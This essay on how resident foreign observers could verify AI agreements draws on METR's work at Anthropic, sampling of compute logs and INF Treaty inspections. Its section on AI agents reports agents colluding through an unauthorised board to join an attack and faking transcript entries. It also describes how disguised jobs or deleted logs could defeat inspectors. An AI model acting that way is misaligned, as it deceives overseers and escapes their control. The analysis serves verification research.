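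METR's longest stay was at Anthropic. For a review earlier in the year, METR had worked largely from documents. It read a version of a company risk report that included five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

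Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A rival state would want its observers to check this same information.

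Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on what was removed. This arrangement can work for a nonprofit that reports to the public, but it could not work for an observer from a rival state, who would report to some of the people from whom Anthropic was hiding the evidence.

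METR restricts what its own staff can learn, too. Its confidentiality rules define six levels of secrecy (METR, 2026). Only the people working on an evaluation may see an unreleased model's outputs, and they refer to the model by an animal codename even when everyone in the conversation knows its identity. METR also warns staff against confirming that it lacks access to something, since that reveals information too. Attackers still stole a key from METR this year that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A host that trusted a foreign observer would still worry about attackers breaching the observer's office.

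Because the access is voluntary, a company can presumably end it at any time. Outsiders would learn little from an early end, since most of these projects last only days or weeks and it might look like a normal one. The wish to be invited back also affects what evaluators write. METR admits in its account of the Hugging Face attack that it knew its report might discourage companies from admitting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Over several years, the same pressure could lead to capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee.

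### Foreign regulators and hired auditors

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested American models before their public release since 2024, by agreement with the companies. That year it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Britain is a close ally of the United States, and these tests mainly show how a nearly finished model behaves. The institute can discover that a model is good at hacking without learning how the company trained it or what other models are in training. If a company stopped sending its models, the first public sign might be a release without the institute's results.

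Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models without a company's consent. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request technical access, including to source code. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers don't place a Commission official inside the laboratory, and the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could probably avoid the Commission's scrutiny for some time.

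The American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They also accepted January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The deadlines implement an accord with the Trump administration. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding.

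An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a commercial reason to keep it happy, and a rival government would not count the auditor's visit as its own inspection. The arrangement could still make a later agreement easier, because companies that admit auditors will have to settle practical matters, such as which logs an outsider may read and who may question staff.

### What each source of information can prove

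*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of an AI agreement into two tasks: verifying that the computing states have declared to each other follows the rules, and verifying that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. A resident observer can help mainly with the first task, and how much depends on which information sources the host opens.

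An observer who walks through a data centre can count racks of chips, trace power and cooling lines, watch deliveries, and confirm that a hall which should be switched off is off. These checks can prove that the site is about as large as its owner declared. A host could install dummy racks or move chips between halls, although a resident would be harder to fool than an occasional visitor. A bigger problem is that AI researchers seldom work beside their chips. An observer in their office would see people at screens, while the jobs they started might be running in another country. The main secrets at risk are the building's layout, its cooling and network design, and its guards' routines, which would be more useful to a saboteur than to a rival engineer.

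**Compute records.** A data centre's scheduling software logs which job ran on which chips and for how long. If the logs are complete and accurate, they can prove that no training run exceeded an agreed size. A dishonest host could delete entries, list busy chips as idle, or label a forbidden run as something else.

Electricity meters can expose some of these tricks. Suppose that 10,000 chips draw 10 megawatts when all are busy and almost nothing when idle. If the log lists a fifth of them as idle all month, but the meter shows a steady 10 megawatts, the log is wrong. A meter is much less useful against a false label, because a forbidden training run and a permitted one can draw the same power. To detect false labels, Baker and colleagues consider using devices that copy the traffic between chips, and having inspectors repeat part of a declared job on a separate cluster to see whether the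 results match. Both methods still need substantial research. Compute records reveal the size and timing of a company's training runs and how it divides its chips between projects, but not necessarily how its methods work.

**Code and experiment logs** are the best evidence of what a job was for. They can show which method a team used, what data it trained on, and what it was trying to improve. But a host could keep a second set of code elsewhere or give a forbidden experiment a harmless name. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to deceive a checker as an unsolved problem. Code also exposes the most valuable algorithmic secrets in a form that a rival could use immediately.

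Plans come up in meetings before they appear in any log, so an observer at the right meeting could learn of a forbidden project before it used any chips. But one person can attend only a few meetings, and managers can hold the important conversation somewhere else. Even honest staff would probably speak less freely with a foreign official in the room. When they did speak freely, they would reveal the company's strategy and its failures, which are valuable because a rival that knows what didn't work can avoid spending money on it.

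**Interviews.** Baker and colleagues think interviews may expose a violation when people's accounts conflict, but they consider the method's effectiveness unclear because it depends on how well people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them. The observer also has to question the right people. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a secret project. Interviews with 15 randomly chosen employees, about as many as METR interviewed at Anthropic, would have only a 26% chance of including at least one of the 20, and that person would still have to reveal something. Even honest answers from one team may not show what other teams are doing, as Harack and colleagues warn in their Oxford report. Interviews can expose almost anything an employee knows, but they also give a foreign intelligence service a chance to find unhappy staff it might recruit.

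A whistleblower can volunteer information that an observer would never think to ask for. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation within a year, a project with 500 participants would almost certainly be reported in that time, while one with 50 would have about a 39% chance. A government would choose its 50 for their loyalty, so the true figure would probably be lower. A resident observer gives whistleblowers someone in the building to approach, but colleagues and security staff may be watching.

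**Internal models.** An observer who sees a model solve a problem knows it has that ability, but learns much less from a failure, because the company may have supplied a weaker version, trained the model to hold back, or kept a better one out of sight. METR's experience at OpenAI shows that a company can also have a good security reason to withhold access to the most relevant model. Using a model reveals what it can do, and a rival that collected enough of its answers could use them to train an imitation.

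Site visits, compute records and meters are mostly enough to check a limit on the size of training runs, but checking a ban on a type of research requires access to code.

### Sampling the compute records

An observer can find a forbidden run without reading the whole log. If the run uses 5% of the recorded chip time, the observer can pick moments of chip time at random and examine the job running at each. Each pick has a 95% chance of missing the forbidden run, so the chance that all *n* picks miss it is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 picks this is about 0.049, so the observer has about a 95% chance of finding the run.

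The same 59 picks are enough for a data centre of any size if the run's share stays at 5%. A 1% share would require 299 picks, and a 0.1% share would require 2,995.

Picking by chip time rather than by job is important. If a month's log contains 10,000 jobs and one of them is the forbidden run, 59 jobs drawn at random would include it less than 1% of the time. Picking by chip time also removes much of the benefit of splitting the run into small jobs, because together they still use 5% of the total chip time, though each one may look more innocent.

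The 95% figure holds only if the host recorded the whole run, the run took place at a declared site, and the reviewer recognises it. Otherwise, the odds are much worse.

| Situation | Chance that 59 picks find the run |
|---|---|
| Honest log, and the reviewer always recognises the run | 95% |
| The reviewer recognises it in half of the picks, independently | 78% |
| A disguise has a 50% chance of fooling the reviewer every time | 48% |
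| The host deletes four-fifths of the run from the log | 46% |
| The run takes place at an undeclared site | 0% |

More picks would solve the problem in the second row but not in the third. If the reviewer sometimes overlooks things, 119 picks restore the 95%. If the disguise works, it works on every pick, so the observer could take thousands and never do better than 50%. Expertise therefore matters more than the number of picks, because an observer who does not know what a forbidden experiment looks like gains little from seeing more of them.

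Sampling can also test whether a set of records is complete. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR drew 100 messages at random from a board the agents had used to communicate, then searched the transcripts from OpenAI for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. The check worked because METR had two records of the same events. An observer in a data centre could run a similar check by picking electricity meter readings at random and asking which job explained each one.

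Sampling also takes time. If an expert needs half a day to understand each job, one person would need about six weeks to check 59 picks. In the earlier worked example, a warning was useful for only about seven weeks. On average, the observer would find the forbidden run on the 20th pick, after two weeks, but an unlucky observer who needed all 59 would have little time left.

False alarms are also a problem. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of innocent jobs, a sample of 59 innocent jobs would produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time. The observer would need a way to resolve these quietly, by asking the engineers for an explanation, before reporting them to a nervous government.

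### When AI agents do the research

AI agents produce far more records than people do. Many of the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at an average of one million tokens, one person reading eight hours a day would need more than thirty years to finish them. METR had six days, so it gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI.

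These agents made the investigation possible, but METR found them unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were examining. METR also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

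A foreign observer who relied on the host's own AI would be in a worse position. An outside AI system would be more trustworthy, but it would see all of the company's secrets. It would have to run on chips inside the laboratory that the host could not alter and that could not send anything out. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

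Agents can also falsify records without any instruction from the company. METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately faked, though all the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. In a laboratory run largely by agents, an honest host could hand over false records without knowing it, whereas inspectors usually worry that the host itself will doctor them.

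The same problem affects any judgement about intent. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. If an observer found a group of agents running a forbidden experiment in the same way, the company might have ordered it or might not have known about it. Interviews would not help if no employee knew about the experiment, and a company that had ordered it could blame the agents.

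Even authorised work is harder to interpret when AI agents do it. A human team usually has a manager who can say why it ran an experiment. An agent may run hundreds of small experiments toward a broad goal, such as making a model more reliable, and some results may be useful for safety while others make the model more capable. A rule based on an experiment's purpose would then be very difficult to apply. A limit on total computing power would be easier to apply because it does not depend on what the agents were trying to do.

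### How early an observer would notice

Some breaches would be visible almost at once. The projects that Baker and colleagues study use thousands of chips for several months. An observer with accurate compute records could see the chips being reserved in the first few days, which would leave a government most of those months to respond.

A gradual speed-up in research is much harder to see, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it also considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator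 in the private report. An observer with access to the private version would have known that the company was much closer to doubling its pace of research than the public report suggested.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The review came out on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15. A resident could send a private warning sooner, since METR began work only in mid-August and was preparing a public document. But even after eleven weeks inside the company, METR described the crossing only as plausible.

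METR's main estimate was also very uncertain. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If a follower kept to the old pace, a leader working at 1.3 times that pace would add less than four months to its lead in a year, while one working at 3 times the pace would add two years. A government might ignore the smaller gain but consider the larger one a reason for war.

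More access might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain. A resident observer can learn what the company knows, perhaps on the same day, but will rarely understand an advance before the people who made it. A new training method might first appear as a good result in one small experiment, and its inventors might need weeks of larger tests to find out whether it mattered.

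Two governments could try to avoid arguments over interpretation by agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as a doubling in the pace of progress. METR used test scores to estimate that Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, an observer with that result could not have said whether the company had reached the trigger.

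## American inspectors at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the closest precedent for stationing a rival's nationals at a sensitive site. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and never to build more. To check that the other side was not building more, each could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. Under the treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987), the American inspectors went to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The Soviet inspectors went to Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the American Pershing II missile.

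Both teams arrived on July 2, 1988. Under an arrangement called portal monitoring, they could watch the gates at all hours and patrol the perimeter but could never enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history. The Federation's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* says neither country had previously accepted round-the-clock inspection of an arms factory.

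### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, a two-stage missile banned by the treaty, and was still assembling the SS-25, a three-stage intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, so the Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave inside an SS-25 canister. Apart from the number of stages, the most useful difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. The inspectors' main technical task was to detect this 20-centimetre difference through the wall of a sealed canister.

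The plant had to send everything large enough to be a banned missile through a single portal, with at most one railway line and one road. It could have two other exits, which the inspectors monitored with sensors. The inspection procedure at the portal depended on the size of the vehicle and what the host declared was inside.

| Vehicle leaving the plant | What the inspectors could do |
|---|---|
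| Too small or too light to hold a banned missile or its longest stage | Weigh and measure it, then let it go |
| Large and heavy enough, but declared to hold no such missile | Look inside, and require proof that any large container was innocent |
| Declared to hold a missile or stage at least as large as a banned one | Weigh, measure and X-ray the canister, and open up to eight a year |

The inspectors chose at random which eight canisters to open. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year, eight openings would have a 10% chance of finding a single hidden SS-20, a 67% chance of finding at least one if there were ten, and a 98% chance if there were 30. The openings could therefore deter a secret programme large enough to matter, but not an attempt to hide a single missile. The X-ray machine, CargoScan, was meant to detect even a single hidden missile by scanning every missile that left the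 plant.

Neither side used all the equipment it was entitled to. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans decided against scales at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union chose not to install an X-ray machine at Magna. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) reported that the Americans had 28 television cameras and an infrared device for measuring vehicles, while the Soviet team had four cameras and a long pole with black and white stripes.

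The pole was good enough at Magna because the inspectors' task there was even simpler. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. If a declared missile stage or large cargo came out, the inspectors checked whether it exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage. The two governments later reduced the length threshold to 3.25 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

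The negotiators had thus let inspectors measure a length and a diameter instead of judging a superpower's intentions. An American and a Soviet officer could read the same measurement and both sign for it without agreeing about what the plant was for. Two inspectors reading an AI company's code might have to agree about its purpose. The measurement also revealed very little, since knowing that a stage is 3.07 metres long does not help anyone build one.

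### What the gate could not show

The inspectors could verify activity only at the plant they were watching, and only from the day they arrived. In early 1990, East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the INF Treaty also covered. Only then did the United States learn that three Eastern European countries had a total of 72 SS-23s (Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). Votkinsk had once assembled SS-23s, but the Soviet Union said it had transferred these missiles before the treaty took effect. If so, portal monitoring would not have detected them, however well it was run.

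General Roland Lajoie, who ran the US On-Site Inspection Agency, conceded in *The INF Treaty* that hiding an SS-20 at the one place where 30 Americans lived "may not be the most likely cheating scenario". The portal was still worth having because it kept the Soviet Union from secretly using its existing assembly line. A secret programme would have needed another one, which satellites or informants might have found. The treaty also allowed each side 185 short-notice inspections of missile bases and other listed sites over the 13 years.

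### Living beside the plant

The American compound covered about two and a half acres and stood 50 yards from the plant's main exit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the team in 1991, wrote in a letter reproduced by the Federation that everyone, including her, spent several 12-hour shifts a week in a small metal building, watching traffic leave the plant. Inspectors had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound. Their hosts often refused, and sent an escort when they agreed. The treaty allowed inspectors to travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only with permission and for leisure.

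Life was more comfortable in Utah, where the Soviet inspectors had an apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. They spoke at local clubs and went to sports events, always with American escorts, but could not visit private homes. The Deseret News' *Work done, 151 Russian inspectors to go home* reports that Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah had predicted they would be trained intelligence agents and worried about the defence companies within their travel zone. Hercules trained its employees in security and put a double fence around the 185 acres open to monitoring, separating that area from the rest of a large rocket-motor complex.

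These precautions seem to have worked. The Los Angeles Times reported that, after a year, neither side had caught an inspector doing anything illegal, though American officials had begun to worry about the cost of protecting secrets from the Soviet inspectors. This is weak evidence that no one spied, but the inspectors were outside the fence and under escort, so they had few chances to learn much.

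The restrictions did not prevent friendships. At least half a dozen marriages came out of the Votkinsk site, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador, told guests at the compound's opening in 1989 that carrying out one treaty faithfully built trust that helped with other disputes. Much of this testimony comes from people who took part and were proud of it. Still, friendship was less of a threat to the inspections than it might be in an AI laboratory. An inspector could not easily misread a tape measure to help hosts he liked, especially when the Americans worked in pairs and their commanders usually changed every month or two.

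### Removing an inspector, and calling home

The host country could reject any proposed resident inspector within 20 days. If it decided that an inspector already there had broken the inspection rules, the other side had to remove that person from the country immediately.

Removing the whole team was much harder. Unless missile assembly stopped for a year, the host could lawfully remove it only by leaving the treaty, which required six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justified leaving. A host could have ignored the notice period, but the breach would have been a warning. The notice and statement make a lawful departure easier to interpret than the sudden expulsions that later inspectors faced in other countries.

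The inspectors also had the right to telephone their embassy at any time, without the host's approval. Each month they gave the host a written report, which both sides signed and to which the host could add comments. Under the AI Futures Project's filtered transparency, by contrast, American and Chinese auditors could send out only reports that both governments had approved. The Soviet Union could let inspectors talk freely because they had so little sensitive information to disclose.

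### The railcar of March 1990

The X-ray machine was the exception, because it could image the inside of the missile. The treaty allowed it to image only a narrow slice, but a powerful enough machine might have revealed details of the rocket motor, including the composition of its fuel. Soviet officials asked for extensive test results before they would accept the machine, and American officials privately called these requests reasonable. Senator Jesse Helms, a critic of arms agreements with Moscow, complained that the machine was late.

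In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum on how CargoScan should work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American technicians installed the last of the equipment in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the way the machine stored images on magnetic tape, to the joint operating procedures and to the X-ray safety rules. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, answered each objection but did not persuade the officials.

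On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. American inspectors measured it by hand, and Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused, but both sides agreed to park the railcar in a heated building in the American compound, where the inspectors could watch it while the two governments talked.

It stayed there for more than a week. The newspaper columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed American technicians. But Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the guards had rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the two sides threw a foam football around. The plant's managers were more worried about the Defence Ministry's fines for late delivery, which had reached $27,000. They asked, only half joking,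 whether the Americans would help pay.

On the evening of March 9, plant officials announced that the missile was leaving. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, had photographs taken and asked for the canister to be opened. The Soviet side opened it, and the inspectors shone flashlights inside and saw three stages, so the missile appeared to be an SS-25. The railcar then left without a scan. Two more missiles left the same day after inspections by hand but no X-ray.

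US Secretary of State James Baker sent an official protest to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days reviewing the procedures with the people who ran the site. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the memorandum. The Americans were scanning missiles by the end of March.

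### Why the treaty survived

Once the canister was open, the Americans could see that the missile had three stages, so the refusal left them uncertain only about the next two missiles. If both had secretly been SS-20s, together they would have carried six warheads, while the Soviet Union was destroying missiles that could carry 3,154.

Paul Nitze, a former American arms negotiator, said that verification was effective if it could detect a militarily significant breach in time to deny the other side any benefit. By that standard, two doubtful railcars hardly mattered. Lifflander remembers the US government officially calling the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, but a presidential report in 1993 listed it among Soviet violations of the treaty. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate, thought that none of the six violations listed was militarily significant,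 and he attributed most of them to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

The Soviet refusal also had an innocent explanation that the Americans could test. If the objections really concerned safety and secrecy, changing the procedures should have ended the dispute, and it did. A host that was hiding SS-20s would probably have found new objections. The Soviet Union also had a reason to cooperate, because its treatment of American inspectors at Votkinsk affected how its own inspectors were treated in Utah, and vice versa.

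Resolving disputes also took goodwill. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, studied three other compliance disputes between Washington and Moscow and concluded that success often depended more on politics than on technical evidence. The INF Treaty's joint commission for settling disputes was useful while both governments wanted the treaty to last. After 2013, when relations had soured, the treaty's procedures failed to settle a dispute over a new Russian cruise missile.

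The CargoScan dispute lasted about a month but did little harm because a few missiles could not change the balance of power. A delay that long might matter more under an AI agreement. In the earlier worked example, a warning was useful for only about seven weeks, and a host could use up more than half of that time by raising questions about data storage and safety, without expelling anyone. An agreement would therefore need a substitute check that inspectors could demand immediately, as Peterson did when he asked for the canister to be opened.

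### The end of the site

INF monitoring ended at midnight on May 31, 2001, when its 13-year term expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. The Russians left Utah, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, which also provided for continuous monitoring. They now counted permitted missiles instead of looking for banned ones. Brookings' *The End of START, the End Game of START's Follow-On* explains that this was valuable because Russia's mobile missiles are hard to count once they leave the factory. Russia had a similar option under START but had not used it as of 2001, the Arms Control Association reported.

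For the last eight years of the arrangement, only the Americans had resident inspectors, and Moscow came to resent it. In the negotiations to replace START, it insisted on having no foreign monitors on Russian territory, according to The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On*. On October 20, 2009, the two governments signed an agreement to close the site. The text, published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), required the monitors to leave by the day START expired and to hand back their buildings, which they had named after Roosevelt, Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln. The last 20 inspectors left on December 4, hours before the treaty ended, according to a US embassy spokesman quoted in AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009), and their departure ended more than 21 years of American monitoring at the site.

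Accounts differ on how hard Washington tried to keep its inspectors at Votkinsk. AFP cited reports that the United States had pushed for an extension and that Moscow had refused. The Washington Times (2009) quoted officials who said the Obama administration had decided not to seek one, and members of each party blamed the other party's president. The replacement treaty, New START, had no portal monitoring. Each side only had to give notice within 48 hours when a missile left the factory, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

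Outsiders could learn very little from the inspectors' departure, because everyone had known the expiry date for years. Yet the head of Russia's missile forces had said that deployment of a new missile, the RS-24, would begin once START expired. An expiry date lets a host remove observers without causing the alarm that expelling them would. A leading AI state that admitted foreign observers without sending any of its own would probably come to resent them, as Russia did, and could wait for the agreement to run out.

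### What would be the gate of an AI data centre?

Portal monitoring worked because a missile has to leave the factory to be useful, and it weighs many tons and needs a railway. Model weights can leave through a cable or on a drive that fits in a pocket. More importantly, they may not need to leave at all. A company can use a model to do AI research in the building where it was trained, so an inspector at the door might see nothing unusual while the laboratory pulled far ahead.

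Chips are the closest equivalent to missiles, and they have to be brought into the site. Inspectors at the loading dock could count them without learning any algorithmic secrets. But the count would show only what the site could do, much as a tour of Votkinsk would have shown that the plant could assemble either missile.

For data, the nearest equivalent to a gate is the network cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) contains a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device", which would copy the traffic entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips so that both sides could check it later. The device would also alter outgoing data to remove places where someone could hide a message. It would handle far more traffic than the gate at Magna, where a vehicle passed about every 20 to 25 minutes. A single 100-gigabit-per-second network link can carry about eight million full-sized packets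 of data each second.

Nobody could inspect all of that by hand, so MIRI's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on random samples. The host would have to commit to its records before it knew which ones the inspectors would pick, much as the managers at Votkinsk had to seal a canister before they knew whether the Americans would open it. Inspectors could then repeat the sampled work on other computers to check whether a declared job was the one that ran. Unlike a tape measurement, this would not show whether the job broke the rules.

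The host would worry, as Soviet officials did about CargoScan, that a machine installed to check one thing might collect another. nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests making the taps simple enough for the host to inspect and letting the host monitor everything they send out. This might prevent a dispute like the one in 1990, provided the two sides settled the details before the first forbidden job could run.

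A stricter gate would let data through in only one direction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes such a design for sites that run finished models, and says it is ready to build with existing technology. But the design requires fixed software and limited connections, so it would suit a military site better than a laboratory where researchers change the code every day.

None of these gates would stop researchers from taking ideas home. This was not a problem for the INF Treaty, which banned missiles but not the knowledge of how to make them. Soviet engineers still knew how to build an SS-20, but building a new force would have taken a long time and a lot of visible work. An AI laboratory that already has its chips could put an idea to use much faster.

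## Foreign scientists in weapons laboratories, from Los Alamos to the Russian and Chinese exchanges

Inspectors at the gate would learn little about an AI laboratory's research, so foreigners who have worked inside nuclear weapons laboratories are a better comparison. The British scientists who helped the United States build the first atomic bomb are the closest precedent, although they came as colleagues and not as inspectors.

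### The British at Los Alamos

Britain initially led the United States in atomic bomb research. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at Birmingham University, predicted that a fairly small mass of uranium-235 would make a bomb. The two countries shared their research until the middle of 1942, when the US Army took over the American programme, the Manhattan Project, and cut the exchange to almost nothing. Fakley's *The British Mission* suggests that by then the Americans no longer expected Britain to contribute anything useful. The British considered building a bomb alone but concluded that they could not finish it in time to affect the war in Europe.

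Roosevelt and Churchill restored the partnership in the Quebec Agreement of August 19, 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or disclosing it to them. When the two sides compared progress, the British, who had spent about £500,000 that year, learned that the American project would cost more than $1 billion. They gave up on a wartime project at home and sent their scientists to America.

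Fakley lists 19 scientists from Britain who went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, while the book *British scientists and the Manhattan Project* counts two dozen. They joined existing groups, and six came to lead joint British-American groups. Frisch led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235. James Tuck suggested explosive lenses, charges shaped to squeeze a bomb's core evenly from all sides. Peierls took over a group of theorists working on the same problem. *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021) quotes Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's second director, who credited the British with most of the laboratory's experience in theoretical hydrodynamics. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, acknowledged their help but thought the United States could have managed without them.

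A guest who does useful work sees much more than an inspector. Peierls's own group produced the calculations on squeezing the core, so he did not have to request them. But according to *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026), none of the British worked in the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy, and Groves's division of the project into separate compartments kept them from seeing all of it.

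The British scientists still took home a great deal of knowledge. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008) describes how Anthony French, a young member of the mission, attended Enrico Fermi's course on neutron physics at Los Alamos and wrote up his notes in England in 1947. William Penney, who had worked on the explosive side of the bomb, went on to lead Britain's own project, which tested a weapon in October 1952. Fakley writes that nobody disputes how much Britain gained. The United States could not take back what the scientists had learned, and a state that expelled observers from its AI laboratories could not do so either.

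### Klaus Fuchs

The worst leak from the British mission went to a third country, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, was a Soviet agent throughout his time at Los Alamos. *The Manhattan Project* dates his spying from 1942, before he came to America. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was closely modelled on the American one. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

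Groves relied on British assurances that Fuchs was trustworthy. A country hosting AI observers would be in a similar position, since neither Washington nor Beijing could properly investigate the past of the other's inspectors. The plans for mutual inspection mainly consider what the United States and China would learn about each other. But another state could recruit one of the inspectors, and then both countries would lose their secrets.

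Keeping the British out would not have made Los Alamos secure. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both Americans, also passed secrets to the Soviet Union from inside the laboratory. This partly supports Choussat and Khoja's argument that secrets leak with or without foreign inspectors. But Fuchs understood the bomb's design far better than Greenglass, a machinist, so adding one well-placed foreigner made a large difference.

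### The broken promise of 1946

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed privately that full cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat, until both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials mislaid their copy of the agreement. Most members of Congress knew nothing of the wartime agreements when they began writing a law on atomic energy. In early 1946 the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project in Canada, had spied for the Soviet Union. The news helped those who wanted strict secrecy.

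President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It created a category of secrets called "restricted data" and barred the government from sharing them with any foreign country, including Britain, which had helped to discover them. In 1948 Britain regained limited access to American atomic information, excluding weapon design, and gave up its right to veto American use of the bomb.

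Nineteen scientists inside the laboratory could not have warned the British government that the promise would be broken, because Congress broke it and nobody at Los Alamos was planning to. An observer in an AI company would be just as unable to foresee such a decision, because the company's engineers might be keeping every rule on the day their government decided to abandon the agreement.

Britain also had no way to punish the breach. It had already handed over its research and closed most of its own programme, so it had nothing left to withhold. This was the same commitment problem, but between two allies that were not considering war with each other. Britain responded by building its own bomb.

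Cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. Congress amended the law, and the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear defence that July. According to Fakley, when they compared weapons they found that their separate work had produced remarkably similar results. The United States had therefore reopened its laboratories when Britain had less to learn from them. A leading AI state might likewise be most willing to admit observers once its secrets had lost much of their value, which would be too late to reassure a rival that was falling behind.

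### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

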